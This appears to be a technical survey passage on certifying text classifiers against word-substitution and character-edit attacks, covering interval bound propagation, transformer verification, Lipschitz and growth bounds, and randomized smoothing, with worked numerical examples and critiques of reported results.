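Awkward variants that keep the correct label do not make a guarantee false, but they make it harder to obtain and can reduce accuracy. Variants that change the correct label are worse, because a classifier that is correct and certified on the original text must be wrong on every such variant.

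Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, write that people should judge whether a change alters the meaning, and that a text should not count as adversarial if annotators are unsure of its label. People cannot check 10^31 variants this way, so every certificate for long texts relies on an automatic rule instead of human judgement.

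### Regions of vector space and real sentences

Jia and colleagues define their set by words, but their proof works with a region that encloses it. For each position they take the vectors of all the permitted words and draw the smallest box around them. If $\phi(w)_j$ is the *j*-th number in the vector of word *w*, the sides of the box are

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

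If each word is a vector of two numbers, with "dull" at (1, 4) and "boring" at (3, 1), the box around them runs from 1 to 3 in the first number and from 1 to 4 in the second. A proof for the box is valid for both words. The box also contains points that match no word, such as (3, 4). If "gripping" lies at (2, 3), the box contains it too, and the proof can succeed only if the classifier would still label the text negative with "gripping" in that position. With vectors of 300 numbers, a box around a handful of words can have 2^300 corners, or about 10^90.

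Because of this excess, a classifier can be robust to every real swap and still not be certified. Jia and colleagues reduced the problem by having the network learn a transformation of the word vectors and drawing the boxes around the transformed vectors. Training for certificates then made the boxes narrower than those around the original vectors for 78.2% of the words that had neighbours, compared with 54.5% after normal training. Their best type of classifier never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews with the original vectors, but reached 72.5% with the transformed ones.

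A certified region can also have a positive radius in vector space but be too small to include most of the words an attacker would try. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between 65,713 words and their nearest neighbours to find out what their certified radius for insertions means in practice. At a radius of 2, their BERT classifier could withstand about 53% of random insertions drawn from a word's five nearest neighbours, but only about 11% of those drawn from its 50 nearest. A smaller network with different vectors and a radius of 0.2 could withstand only about 7% of insertions drawn from the three nearest words.

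Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between a geometric region and the sentences it is meant to represent the "embedding gap". They worked with vectors for whole sentences. A small region around such a vector is easy to verify but may contain few or no rewordings of the sentence. A larger region contains more rewordings but is harder to verify and may include sentences with a different meaning. They propose that researchers report how well a verified region covers new rewordings, along with the share of regions they could verify, because that share can be high even when the regions contain almost no real sentences.

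### Guarantees against an unknown attacker

An attacker does not have to use the defender's synonym list. Zeng and colleagues object that earlier certified defences assume the defender knows how the attacker generates synonyms. The TextFooler attack may have 50 candidate substitutes for a word, while BERT-Attack generates substitutes with a language model during the attack, so no list of them exists in advance. Other attacks misspell words instead of replacing them with synonyms.

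The certificate does not cover a text with even one word swap that is missing from the defender's list. In the benchmark from *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), attackers could change up to 10% of the words in a film review, or about 20 words in a review of average length. If the list contains 90% of the swaps an attacker might make, the chance that 20 random swaps are all on it is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance is lower if the attacker looks for swaps that are not on the list.

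An accuracy score under TextFooler also means little unless the reader knows how many replacements the attack could try for each word. *MaskPure* (2024), a paper on another defence, reports that FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, kept 30.2% accuracy when TextFooler had 12 candidates per word and 7.3% when it had 50.

Zeng and colleagues respond by dropping the list. Their set contains every text that differs from the original in at most *d* words, and the new words can be anything, including synonyms, typos and invented words. They report certifying more than half of the items in a news dataset against any change to five words, and more than half of the sentences in a film-review dataset against any change to two.

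Although this set is wider in one way, it leaves out a review with 20 harmless synonyms, which a list-based certificate could cover. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, attackers could change 30% of the words in a news item, or about 13 words on average, which is well over five. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports that the attack changed 5.1% of the words in film reviews on average, or about 11 words in a 208-word review.

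Dropping the list also extends the guarantee to changes that reverse the correct label. Zeng and colleagues note that the sentiment of a film-review sentence largely depends on a few specific words. Their formal definition excludes alterations that change the meaning, but the calculation behind the certificate uses only the number of changed words. A classifier certified on "the acting was really dull" against any one-word change would have to give "the acting was really brilliant" the same label. This kind of guarantee suits classifying news by topic better, since many words in an article usually point to the same topic.

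A defender therefore has to choose between a synonym list, which real attackers can evade by using other words, and a set without a list, which includes texts whose correct label is different. The set without a list is reasonable when *d* is small and the text is long, with plenty of redundant evidence. For short opinions, a synonym list is closer to what a certificate should mean, even though it covers fewer attacks.

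### SAFER at 9.5% under TextFooler

These differences can make published results confusing, as they do for SAFER. This method, by Ye and colleagues, classifies a text by running a model on many copies with randomly swapped words and taking a vote. They certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT against an attacker who may replace every word with a substitute from their list. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, list SAFER on IMDB at 93.5% clean accuracy and 9.5% under the TextFooler attack.

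If both figures described the same classifier and the same reviews, at least 77.85% of the reviews would be certified and still be attacked successfully, which is impossible if the attack uses only changes in the perturbation set.

The 9.5% figure for SAFER is doubtful. Ten other rows of the table also appear in the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, and their accuracies under TextFooler match to within half a point. For SAFER, however, Li and colleagues report 91.5% clean accuracy and 39.5% under TextFooler. The lower figure would also make SAFER weaker than BERT with no defence, which scored 10.3%. The most likely explanation is a copying error that dropped the 3 from 39.5, though nothing proves it.

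Other measurements are consistent with this. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports figures between 23.8% and 38.2% for SAFER under three attacks on film reviews, and *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) counts SAFER among the best defences on IMDB.

| Source of the figure | What SAFER faced | Accuracy on IMDB with BERT |
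|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Every text their own synonym list allows (certified) | 87.35% |
| Zhang and colleagues | TextFooler texts that had fooled an undefended model | 83.8% |
| Li and colleagues | TextFooler aimed at SAFER, with a different list | 39.5% |
| Bouri and Saoud | TextFooler | 9.5% |

Zhang and colleagues tested SAFER with an attack developed by finding weaknesses in another model, so their test was easier than Li and colleagues'. Bouri and Saoud list Zhang and colleagues' own method, Text-CRS, at 84.4%, a figure from this easier test. Text-CRS appears to beat SAFER by almost 75 points in Bouri and Saoud's table, but it led by only 0.6 points in Zhang and colleagues' test.

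Even 39.5% is far below 87.35%, partly because Li and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker and the defender different synonym lists. The attacker drew up to 50 synonyms per word from counter-fitted vectors, while SAFER, the defender, used a list built from ordinary vectors. They report that 69.7% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's vocabulary, and that the attacker's list covered 73% of the defender's synonyms for those words. A certificate depends instead on the share of the attacker's synonyms that the defender's list covers. When Li and colleagues let SAFER use the attacker's list on news items, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6%.

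The other reason is that Li and colleagues did not test the classifier that the proof describes. SAFER's certificate concerns the share of votes for each label, but they averaged the model's raw scores over the copies. With votes instead of averaged scores, accuracy on the news items rose from 31.8% to 78.6%, without a shared list.

They averaged the scores because TextFooler looks for words whose replacement lowers the model's confidence, and votes are often so one-sided that a single swap barely changes them, which gives the attack little information about which words to replace. The 78.6% may therefore overstate SAFER's robustness to a better attack. Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both recommend averaged scores for fair comparisons between defences. But the averaged version has no certificate, so successful attacks on it don't show that a certificate is wrong.

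Ye and colleagues showed that TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy to 20.1%, then wrote that SAFER's accuracy under the attack must be at least 87.35%. That follows only if all of TextFooler's substitutions come from their synonym list, and they left attacks that use other substitutions to future work.

A benchmark could separate these cases by running attacks against the voting classifier and checking whether each successful attack uses only words on the certified list. If an attack uses an unlisted word, the list is too narrow for that attacker. If it uses only listed words and the review has a certificate, the proof or its implementation is wrong, unless the certificate is statistical and the attack falls within the small failure rate it allows.

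## Proving robustness by bounding the network's outputs

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method used in both of the 2019 papers that brought certificates to neural text classifiers. It starts with ranges for the word vectors and computes a range for each later value in turn, ending with the label scores. A text is certified if the lowest score in the correct label's range is above the highest score in every other label's range.

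### The rules for each layer

The first ranges come from the box that Jia and colleagues draw around the vectors of a word's permitted substitutes. Each type of layer then needs a rule for turning its input ranges into output ranges.

A linear layer computes weighted sums of the form $z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$. If each input $x_j$ lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, the sum is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at the bottom of their ranges and inputs with negative weights are at the top:

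$$\ell_z = \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j \ell_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j u_j + b$$

Swapping $\ell_j$ and $u_j$ gives the upper bound.

ReLU, a common step between linear layers, replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output never falls when its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an input range gives the range of possible outputs. For example, [−2, 3] becomes [0, 3].

Some networks also multiply two numbers that both depend on the text. The lowest and highest products always occur at the ends of the two ranges, so we only need to compute four products. For [−1, 2] and [3, 4], these are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the range is [−4, 8].

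Softmax turns a list of scores $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into positive weights that sum to one. The weight of item *c* is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

$$u_c^{\text{weight}} = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Jia and colleagues took the rules for linear layers and ReLU from work on images. They derived the rules for products and softmax themselves, because text classifiers with memory or attention need them.

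### A robust prediction without a certificate

A robust prediction can fail certification because the box includes points that match no word. Suppose a word and its two synonyms each have a vector of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The network's score is 2*a* − *b* − 0.5, and a positive score means the label is correct.

| Point | *a* | *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
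| First synonym | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Second synonym | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Worst corner of the box | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The network labels all three words correctly, so it is robust. The box runs from 0.5 to 1.0 in *a* and from 0.2 to 0.6 in *b*, and the linear rule combines the lowest *a* with the highest *b*, although no word has that vector. The resulting lower bound is −0.1, so IBP cannot certify the network's robustness.

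Huang and colleagues avoid this loss in the first layer. They run that layer on each permitted vector and take the lowest and highest results, which here are 0.3 and 0.9, so the word is certified. These bounds also hold for every point between the three vectors, because a linear function on a triangle takes its lowest and highest values at corners. With more vectors, the triangle becomes a shape with more corners, which they call a simplex. From the second layer on, they use ordinary intervals.

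Their attacker may change up to δ symbols, and running the first layer on every combination would take too long. They run it only on versions with a single change, but multiply each change by δ. If $x_0$ is the vector of the original sentence and $p_m$ that of the *m*-th version with one change, the corners are $x_0$ and

$$x_0 + \delta\,(p_m - x_0)$$

Every sentence with up to δ changes lies between these corners. For a sentence of 26 letters, where each letter has one possible typo, the first layer has to process 27 vectors, however many typos the attacker is allowed to make.

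The drawback is that the bound allows the most damaging change to happen δ times. For example, a text of eight words, each with one substitute, might have a linear score of 1.0. Three of the substitutes lower the score by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the other five lower it by 0.1 each. An attacker who may change two words can bring the score down to 0.5, and the simplex gives a bound of 1.0 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. A box, which lets all eight words change, gives −0.2 at best. But if the attacker may change every word, as Jia and colleagues assumed, the simplex bound falls to 1.0 − 8 × 0.3 = −1.4, and the box is the better choice.

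Jia and colleagues recover some of the loss in another way, with a learned transformation of the word vectors. In the three-word example, a transformation that computed 2*a* − *b* for each word would give 1.4, 1.3 and 0.8. The range of these numbers is [0.8, 1.4], and subtracting 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.3, the same as the simplex. The transformation has to come before the box is drawn. When they drew the box first and then passed it through the learned layer, the network did no better than without the layer.

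### Training for narrow ranges

Ordinary training does nothing to keep the ranges narrow, so IBP can certify almost none of the resulting network's predictions. Both groups therefore added the bound to the training loss. In the version of Jia and colleagues, training minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \left[(1-\kappa)\,\ell_\theta(x,y) + \kappa\,\ell_\theta^{\text{worst}}(x,y)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered text. The second is the loss computed from the worst scores that the ranges allow, and κ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

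The IBP term can only overestimate the worst-case loss, whereas the attack in adversarial training may underestimate it. So when the IBP term is small, the loss on every permitted variant is small too. Jia and colleagues gave the term a final weight of 0.8 for film reviews, and Huang and colleagues raised its weight gradually from 0 to 0.75. With this training, each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

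Jia and colleagues also widened the box gradually. A factor ε grows from 0 to 1 during training, and for each coordinate the lower end of the range is

$$\phi(x_i)_j - \epsilon\,\bigl(\phi(x_i)_j - \ell_{ij}\bigr)$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is the vector of the original word. The upper end moves in the same way. In the three-word example the lower bound on the score is 0.9 − ε, so the network would pass easily at first and fail only once ε exceeded 0.9.

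They report that using the full box from the start lowered certified accuracy by about five points for their convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filter at every position in the text, and by about 20 points for their other two classifiers. However, κ was also growing in those runs. With κ held fixed, gradually widening the box raised certified accuracy by 9.2 points for the CNN but by only 3.5 and 1.0 points for the others. These differences seem to come from single training runs, so the smaller ones may be due to chance.

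### Results of the 2019 experiments

Jia and colleagues tested five classifiers on two tasks. One was labelling IMDB film reviews. In the other, SNLI, the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker may change only the second sentence. Each cell below gives accuracy under the genetic attack, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

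| Classifier | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, average of word vectors | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention between the sentences | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

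With certified training, the two figures differ by at most 2.3 points, so they give the robust accuracy of these classifiers almost exactly. The proofs also took only seconds to compute, compared with hours for the attack.

For the other classifiers the gap is wide, and it is unclear from the table alone whether the attack was too weak or the ranges too loose. On SNLI, the attention model trained with data augmentation comes within three points of the one given certified training when both are under attack, but IBP can certify only 1.4% of the augmentation-trained model's answers.

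Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that loose ranges explain much of the gap. They checked every variant and found that an ordinary classifier was robust to three synonym swaps on 69.8% of film-review sentences. IBP failed to verify most of these sentences, partly because the vectors of synonyms were far apart. Switching to vectors that place synonyms close together raised the number of sentences IBP could verify by up to 33.2%.

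For models trained with the bound, IBP verified about as many sentences as exhaustive checking did. These models also had the highest robust accuracy in each experiment. Their lead over adversarial training was large for typos in film-review sentences but smaller in the other two cases. They scored 87.1% against 81.6% for two typos on AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, and 76.5% against 74.6% for three synonym swaps. Their clean accuracy was lower in all three cases.

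Jia and colleagues also looked at reviews that their CNN classified correctly until the genetic attack altered them. Before the attack, the CNN with certified training was more than 70% confident in the correct label for only 14% of these reviews, compared with 92% for the CNN with ordinary training. The attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed. The errors that remained after certified training were thus mostly on reviews the model was already unsure about, so a developer could partly anticipate them from its confidence.

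### Why ranges widen with depth and attention

All these networks were shallow. Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen as layers were added, because IBP does not account for how numbers that depend on the same input are related.

Suppose *x* and *y* both lie between −1 and 1, and a layer outputs their sum and their difference. Interval bound propagation (IBP) correctly gives [−2, 2] for each. If a second layer does the same to these outputs, the results are 2*x* and 2*y*, which still lie between −2 and 2. But IBP gives [−4, 4], because it allows the sum and the difference to both be 2 at the same time, which is impossible for *x* and *y* in this range. After twelve such layers, the ranges from IBP are 64 times as wide as the true ones.

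An LSTM, which reads a text word by word and updates a memory at each step, has a similar problem because a 200-word review takes 200 steps. This may be why it had the lowest certified accuracy of the three IMDB classifiers. Long chains of steps do not rule out certificates, however. In a test on artificial sequences of three to ten words, an LSTM had to judge whether the first and last words were the same while an attacker could replace every word in between. It reached 100% certified accuracy after certified training.

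Attention, the core mechanism of transformer models such as BERT, adds further difficulties. For each word, an attention layer computes three vectors called the query, key and value. It multiplies the word's query by the key of every word to get scores, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and averages the values using those weights.

The query and the key both depend on the text, so interval bound propagation (IBP) has to multiply two ranges. If both are the same number *x* between −1 and 1, their product *x*² lies in [0, 1], but the interval rule gives [−1, 1].

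The softmax weights also make the bounds looser. Suppose two words have scores between −1 and 1, so each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both values are 5, the weighted average is always 5, because the weights sum to one. IBP bounds each weight separately, so it gives a range from 1.2 to 8.8.

With attention, each position's output also depends on every other position, so errors from one altered word spread across the whole text in a single layer. The attention model in the SNLI experiments still reached 72.4% certified accuracy, but it used attention only once, between two short sentences, whereas a transformer uses it in every layer.

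### Tighter bounds for transformers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, published the first method for certifying transformers. They describe each number *z* in the network by two linear functions of the input instead of two constants:

$$\underline{\Lambda}\,x + \underline{\Delta} \;\le\; z(x) \;\le\; \overline{\Lambda}\,x + \overline{\Delta}$$

Because the bounds still refer to *x*, terms can cancel. In the example with sums and differences, the bounds would be exact after any number of layers.

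The difficult step is multiplication, since a product of two linear functions is not linear. If *x* lies between $\ell_x$ and $u_x$, and *y* between $\ell_y$ and $u_y$, then $(x-\ell_x)(y-\ell_y)$ cannot be negative, and neither can $(x-\ell_x)(u_y-y)$. Multiplying these out gives a flat plane below the product and another above it:

$$\ell_y x + \ell_x y - \ell_x \ell_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + \ell_x y - \ell_x u_y$$

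Finally, Shi and colleagues look for the lowest lead the correct label can have when the vectors of chosen words move by up to a distance ε, which takes one line of arithmetic for a linear bound. They then search for the largest ε at which the lead stays positive. Their certified distances were significantly larger than those from IBP and reflected which words mattered for the sentiment of a sentence. But as with other regions around word vectors, a certified distance may be too small to reach any actual synonym.

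Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues followed in 2021 with a method based on zonotopes. A zonotope represents each number as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1, so the method can track how two numbers that depend on the same unknown vary together. Steps such as multiplication add unknowns, so their number grows from layer to layer. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes how the method merges unknowns to save time and uses the fact that softmax weights sum to one, information that IBP lost in the example above. It attributes better speed and precision to these techniques.

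*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) introduced new bounds on softmax. They verified significantly more predictions than earlier linear bounds on attention networks that recognise handwritten digits, and they also helped on a transformer for film-review sentences.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) revisits the planes that bound a product. The plane that Shi and colleagues place above *xy* is close to the product at some points and far from it at others. If *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1, this plane gives *xy* ≤ *x*. At *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.1, the product is 0.09 but the bound is 0.9. A second, equally valid plane gives *xy* ≤ *y*, which is a bound of 0.1 at the same point.

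Taking the smaller of the two everywhere would be best, but the result is no longer a plane, and carrying both through the network would double the work again and again. Liu and colleagues use the fact that the minimum of two numbers *A* and *B* can be written with a ReLU:

$$\min(A, B) = A - \text{ReLU}(A - B)$$

Researchers already have many ways to put linear bounds on a ReLU. Since ReLU(*A* − *B*) is at least α(*A* − *B*) for any α between 0 and 1, the product is at most (1 − α)*A* + α*B*, a weighted average of the two planes. Setting α = 0 gives the plane used by Shi and colleagues. One version of the new method picks a plane by a simple rule, while the other adjusts the bounds step by step until it finds a certificate or stops without one.

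They compared both versions with the 2020 method on 1,400 verification tasks, using ten models, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The new bounds, especially those from the step-by-step search, were tighter on most tasks but took longer to compute. The 2020 method was still the state-of-the-art baseline, which suggests that progress on text transformers has been slow.

### Certificates from a limit on sensitivity

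Inserting or deleting a character shifts everything after it and changes the length of the text, but interval bound propagation needs a fixed number of positions. Even if an attacker can only replace characters, a box that allows any character at any position contains every text of that length, so no useful certificate is possible.

LipsLev, a method from Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoids boxes altogether. It computes a Lipschitz constant *G*, a limit on how much one edit can change the lead of the correct label over a rival. If the lead on a text is *g*, then *k* edits can reduce it by at most *kG*, so the certified radius is

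$$\left\lfloor \frac{g}{G} \right\rfloor$$

rounded down to a whole number and taken for the rival with the smallest result. A lead of 3.2 with *G* = 1.5 gives a radius of two edits.

For a convolutional network, *G* is a product of one factor per layer:

$$G = \lVert w_y - w_k \rVert \cdot \prod_i M(K^{(i)}) \cdot M(E)$$

*M(E)* covers the step from characters to vectors. Inserting or deleting a character changes the sequence by the length of its vector, and replacing one changes it by the distance between the two vectors, so *M(E)* is the largest possible change. For a convolutional layer, *M(K)* is the sum of the sizes of the filter's weight matrices, since each matrix is applied to a changed character once as the filter moves along the text. The last factor measures how much the weights on the network's final features differ between the two labels. Multiplying the factors requires a distance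 measure for vector sequences that may contain different numbers of vectors, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues use one that equals edit distance when the sequences are plain text.

An ordinary network's *G* is far too large for this to work. On film-review sentences it was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how vector size was measured, and no prediction had a certificate. Adding *G* to the training loss as a penalty did not solve the problem. With a strong penalty, one network reached 55.7% certified accuracy, the same score as a classifier that gives every sentence the same label. The method therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's own factor during training, which keeps *G* at 1 or below.

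For each dataset, the table gives results in per cent for the version of the classifier with the highest LipsLev result. The first column comes from checking every text within one edit.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, 1 edit | IBP, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| Film-review sentences | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
| IMDB reviews | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 5.90 |
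| Fake-news articles | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 75.33 |

On AG News, LipsLev fails to certify more than a third of the items that are robust to one edit. Checking every variant with two edits was infeasible, but an attack left 46.47% of the items correctly classified, so robust accuracy lies between 13.93% and 46.47%. The fake-news results are much better but come from only 50 articles.

IBP did better than LipsLev on full film reviews, even though the networks had been trained for LipsLev. To make IBP handle insertions and deletions, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the network's first layers on every text within one edit of the original. There were up to 85,686 such texts per news item, which made training with IBP impractical. IBP was also slower than checking each variant directly, so it had no practical use here. LipsLev needs only one run of the network and took about a hundredth of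 a second on AG News, compared with about half a minute for the alternatives.

Longer texts were easier to certify. News items with a LipsLev certificate averaged 259 characters, and those without averaged 228. Exhaustive checking showed the same pattern, so it reflects the classifiers' actual robustness as well as the proof method. Changing one character probably matters less in a longer text.

Extending the method to transformers is difficult, partly because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Most language models also take tokens, which are chunks of several characters, as input, and a single edit can change how a word splits into tokens. A proof would need to bound the effect of this splitting too.

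### Growth bounds

A Lipschitz constant is one number for the whole network. Bouri and Saoud use a table of numbers instead, which they call a growth bound matrix. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is an upper limit, valid everywhere in a chosen region, on how fast output *i* can change as input *j* changes. If an attacker changes each input *j* by $\delta_j$, output *i* can move by at most

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

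When the correct label leads a rival by more than the sum of the two labels' limits, no such change can reverse their order.

In the three-word example the score is 2*a* − *b* − 0.5, so the limits are 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*. The second synonym differs from the original word by 0.5 in *a* and 0.4 in *b*. The inequality allows the score to fall by 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.4, from 0.9 to −0.5. The actual fall is 0.6, because the lower *b* partly offsets the lower *a*. The matrix records only the size of each effect, not its direction, so its bound here is even looser than IBP's −0.1.

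Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all the entries to the training loss, which encourages the network to react less to every input. This reduced the sum from 96.5 to 45.3 for an LSTM that reads reviews in both directions. The entries are easy to compute for a convolutional layer, where each is the largest filter weight that can connect the input to the output. Computing them for an LSTM requires interval arithmetic on the formulas inside each cell, the unit that processes one word.

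Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on curvature, meaning how fast the sensitivities themselves change. If $T_{ijk}$ bounds the second derivative of output *i* with respect to inputs *j* and *k*, their inequality is

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

For the same network and the same *M*, the resulting guarantee cannot be tighter, although they describe it that way. The first sum is already a valid bound, and the second is never negative, so adding it can only loosen the bound or leave it unchanged.

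Curvature could help if the first sum used the network's sensitivity at the original text instead of the largest sensitivity in the region. For example, suppose *F(x)* = *x*² for *x* between −1 and 1, and the input moves from 0 to 0.1. The true change is 0.01. The largest slope in the region is 2, so the matrix alone gives 0.2, and the inequality with the curvature term gives 0.21. The slope at the starting point is 0, so using it would leave only the curvature term, which is exactly 0.01. The published proof starts from this local slope and then replaces it with the larger regional limit. Keeping the local slope would require a smooth network, without steps such as max pooling. Max pooling passes on only the strongest response in the text, so it changes abruptly when a different position becomes the strongest.

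The curvature penalty may still improve robustness by favouring smoother networks, regardless of what the inequality proves. A convolutional network with ReLU and max pooling has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so the penalty has no effect on it. Bouri and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth function.

The LSTM's curvature limits cover only the last cell in each reading direction. A word swap early in a review affects that cell through the memory of all the cells in between. A certificate for the whole review would also need limits on how much that memory can change, and chaining those limits over hundreds of words would probably loosen the bound, much as chaining does in IBP. Both growth-bound papers measure robustness with attacks, so their results do not show how many texts the inequalities could certify.

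## Proving robustness by voting over randomly altered copies

Randomized smoothing needs only the labels that a model gives to many randomly altered copies of a text, whereas interval bounds, Lipschitz constants and growth bounds all depend on the network's internal structure. The label with the most votes becomes the prediction, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on how many votes could change if someone edited the text.

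Researchers call the original model *f* the base classifier. If *Z* is a random copy of the text *x*, the vote share of label *c* is

$$g(x,c) = P\bigl(f(Z) = c\bigr)$$

and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest share.

The calculation works because similar texts produce many of the same copies. Suppose each copy of "the acting was really dull" is made by deleting most of the words at random, and an attacker changes "dull" to "boring". A copy that has lost the final word of the sentence, such as "acting really", could come from either version, and *f* gives it the same label in both cases. Only copies that keep the final word can get a different label. If 10% of copies keep it, the swap can change at most 10% of the votes, whatever model *f* is.

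More generally, let *q* be the share of copies of *x* that have no equally likely counterpart among the copies of the altered text. No label's vote share can then rise or fall by more than *q*. In the worst case the leading label *y* loses *q* and the runner-up *y′* gains it, so the prediction is safe if

$$g(x,y) - g(x,y') > 2q$$

For example, if a label wins by 85% to 15% and *q* is 0.1, an attacker cannot bring the result closer than 75% to 25%. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the base classifier on its own may be as easy to fool as before.

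### Estimating the vote from a sample

A 200-word review with 100 possible replacements for each word has 10^400 possible altered copies. That is too many to count every vote, so certificates rely on a random sample of the copies.

For their method SAFER, Ye and colleagues drew *n* = 5,000 copies per review and accepted a δ = 1% risk of error. With *L* possible labels, they subtract a safety margin from the lead in the sample before comparing it with 2*q*:

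$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln L}{2n}}$$

For two labels the margin is 0.046, so a lead of 0.50 in the sample counts as 0.454.

Two later methods, *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), delete words or bytes at random. The first author of both papers is Zhuoqun Huang, not the Po-Sen Huang who led the 2019 work on interval bounds. Both methods use one batch of copies to choose the label and a separate batch to estimate its share of the votes. Using the same batch for both could make the estimate too high, because the winning label may owe part of its lead to luck.

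CERT-ED uses 1,000 altered copies to choose a label and 4,000 to estimate that label's share of the vote. If the classifier assigns the label to 3,840 of the 4,000, the label's true share is at least about 0.955 with 95% confidence. RS-Del abstains when this lower limit is below the share needed to win. CERT-ED still gives a label when its two batches produce different winners, but with a certified radius of zero.

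At 95% confidence, a text that is not robust has up to a 5% chance of receiving a certificate anyway. This is a weak standard compared with the 99.9% that a public leaderboard requires, and a stricter one would lower the limit only slightly. In the example with 3,840 votes, 99.9% confidence lowers it from about 0.955 to about 0.950.

The larger drawback is having to run the model thousands of times per text. CERT-ED, which Huang and colleagues used with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, took 3.3 seconds per film review on a data-centre GPU. The interval certificates of Jia and colleagues took about 0.005 seconds each, although for a far smaller network. A smoothed classifier also needs many runs for an ordinary prediction, whereas a network trained with interval bounds needs one.

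### Random synonyms

SAFER makes its copies by replacing every word with a random member of that word's replacement set, which may include the word itself. The attacker chooses from a separate list of synonyms. If the attacker swaps "dull" for "boring", the random replacement comes from the set for "boring", which may share most of its members with the set for "dull".

Let *oᵢ* be the overlap for word *i*, meaning the smallest share of its replacement set that also belongs to the set of any permitted synonym. A copy of the original could also come from the altered text only if every one of its replacements lies in both sets. If the attacker may change every word, this gives

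$$q = 1 - \prod_i o_i$$

Because the overlaps multiply, small differences matter a great deal. For a text with ten replaceable words, the results are:

| Overlap for each word | Share of copies in common | *q* | Lead needed (2*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.096 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.651 | 1.30 |

A unanimous vote gives the largest possible lead, 1, so a text with overlaps of 0.90 can never be certified. With 100 replaceable words, certification requires overlaps above 0.993 even when the vote is unanimous.

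Film reviews often have over 200 words, yet Ye and colleagues certified most of them because of how they chose replacement sets. Starting from a word, they collect its synonyms, the synonyms of those synonyms, and so on until the group stops growing. If the group has fewer than 100 words, it becomes the replacement set for each of its members. The overlap between any two members' sets is then exactly 1, so the attacker gains nothing by swapping one member for another.

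For these small groups, SAFER has much the same effect as giving all synonyms one vector, since it is impossible to tell from a random copy which member the writer used. Merging vectors failed for Jia and colleagues because long chains of synonyms put "good" and "terrible" in the same class. In larger groups, SAFER uses only the 100 members closest to each word, which keeps the replacements closer in meaning but reduces the overlap to below 1.

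Limiting replacement sets to 100 words is a compromise. With a convolutional network on IMDB, certified accuracy was 65.6% with a limit of 20 words, 81.2% with 100 and 65.1% with 1,000. Smaller sets overlap too little, while very large ones garble the copies so badly that the base classifier makes more mistakes.

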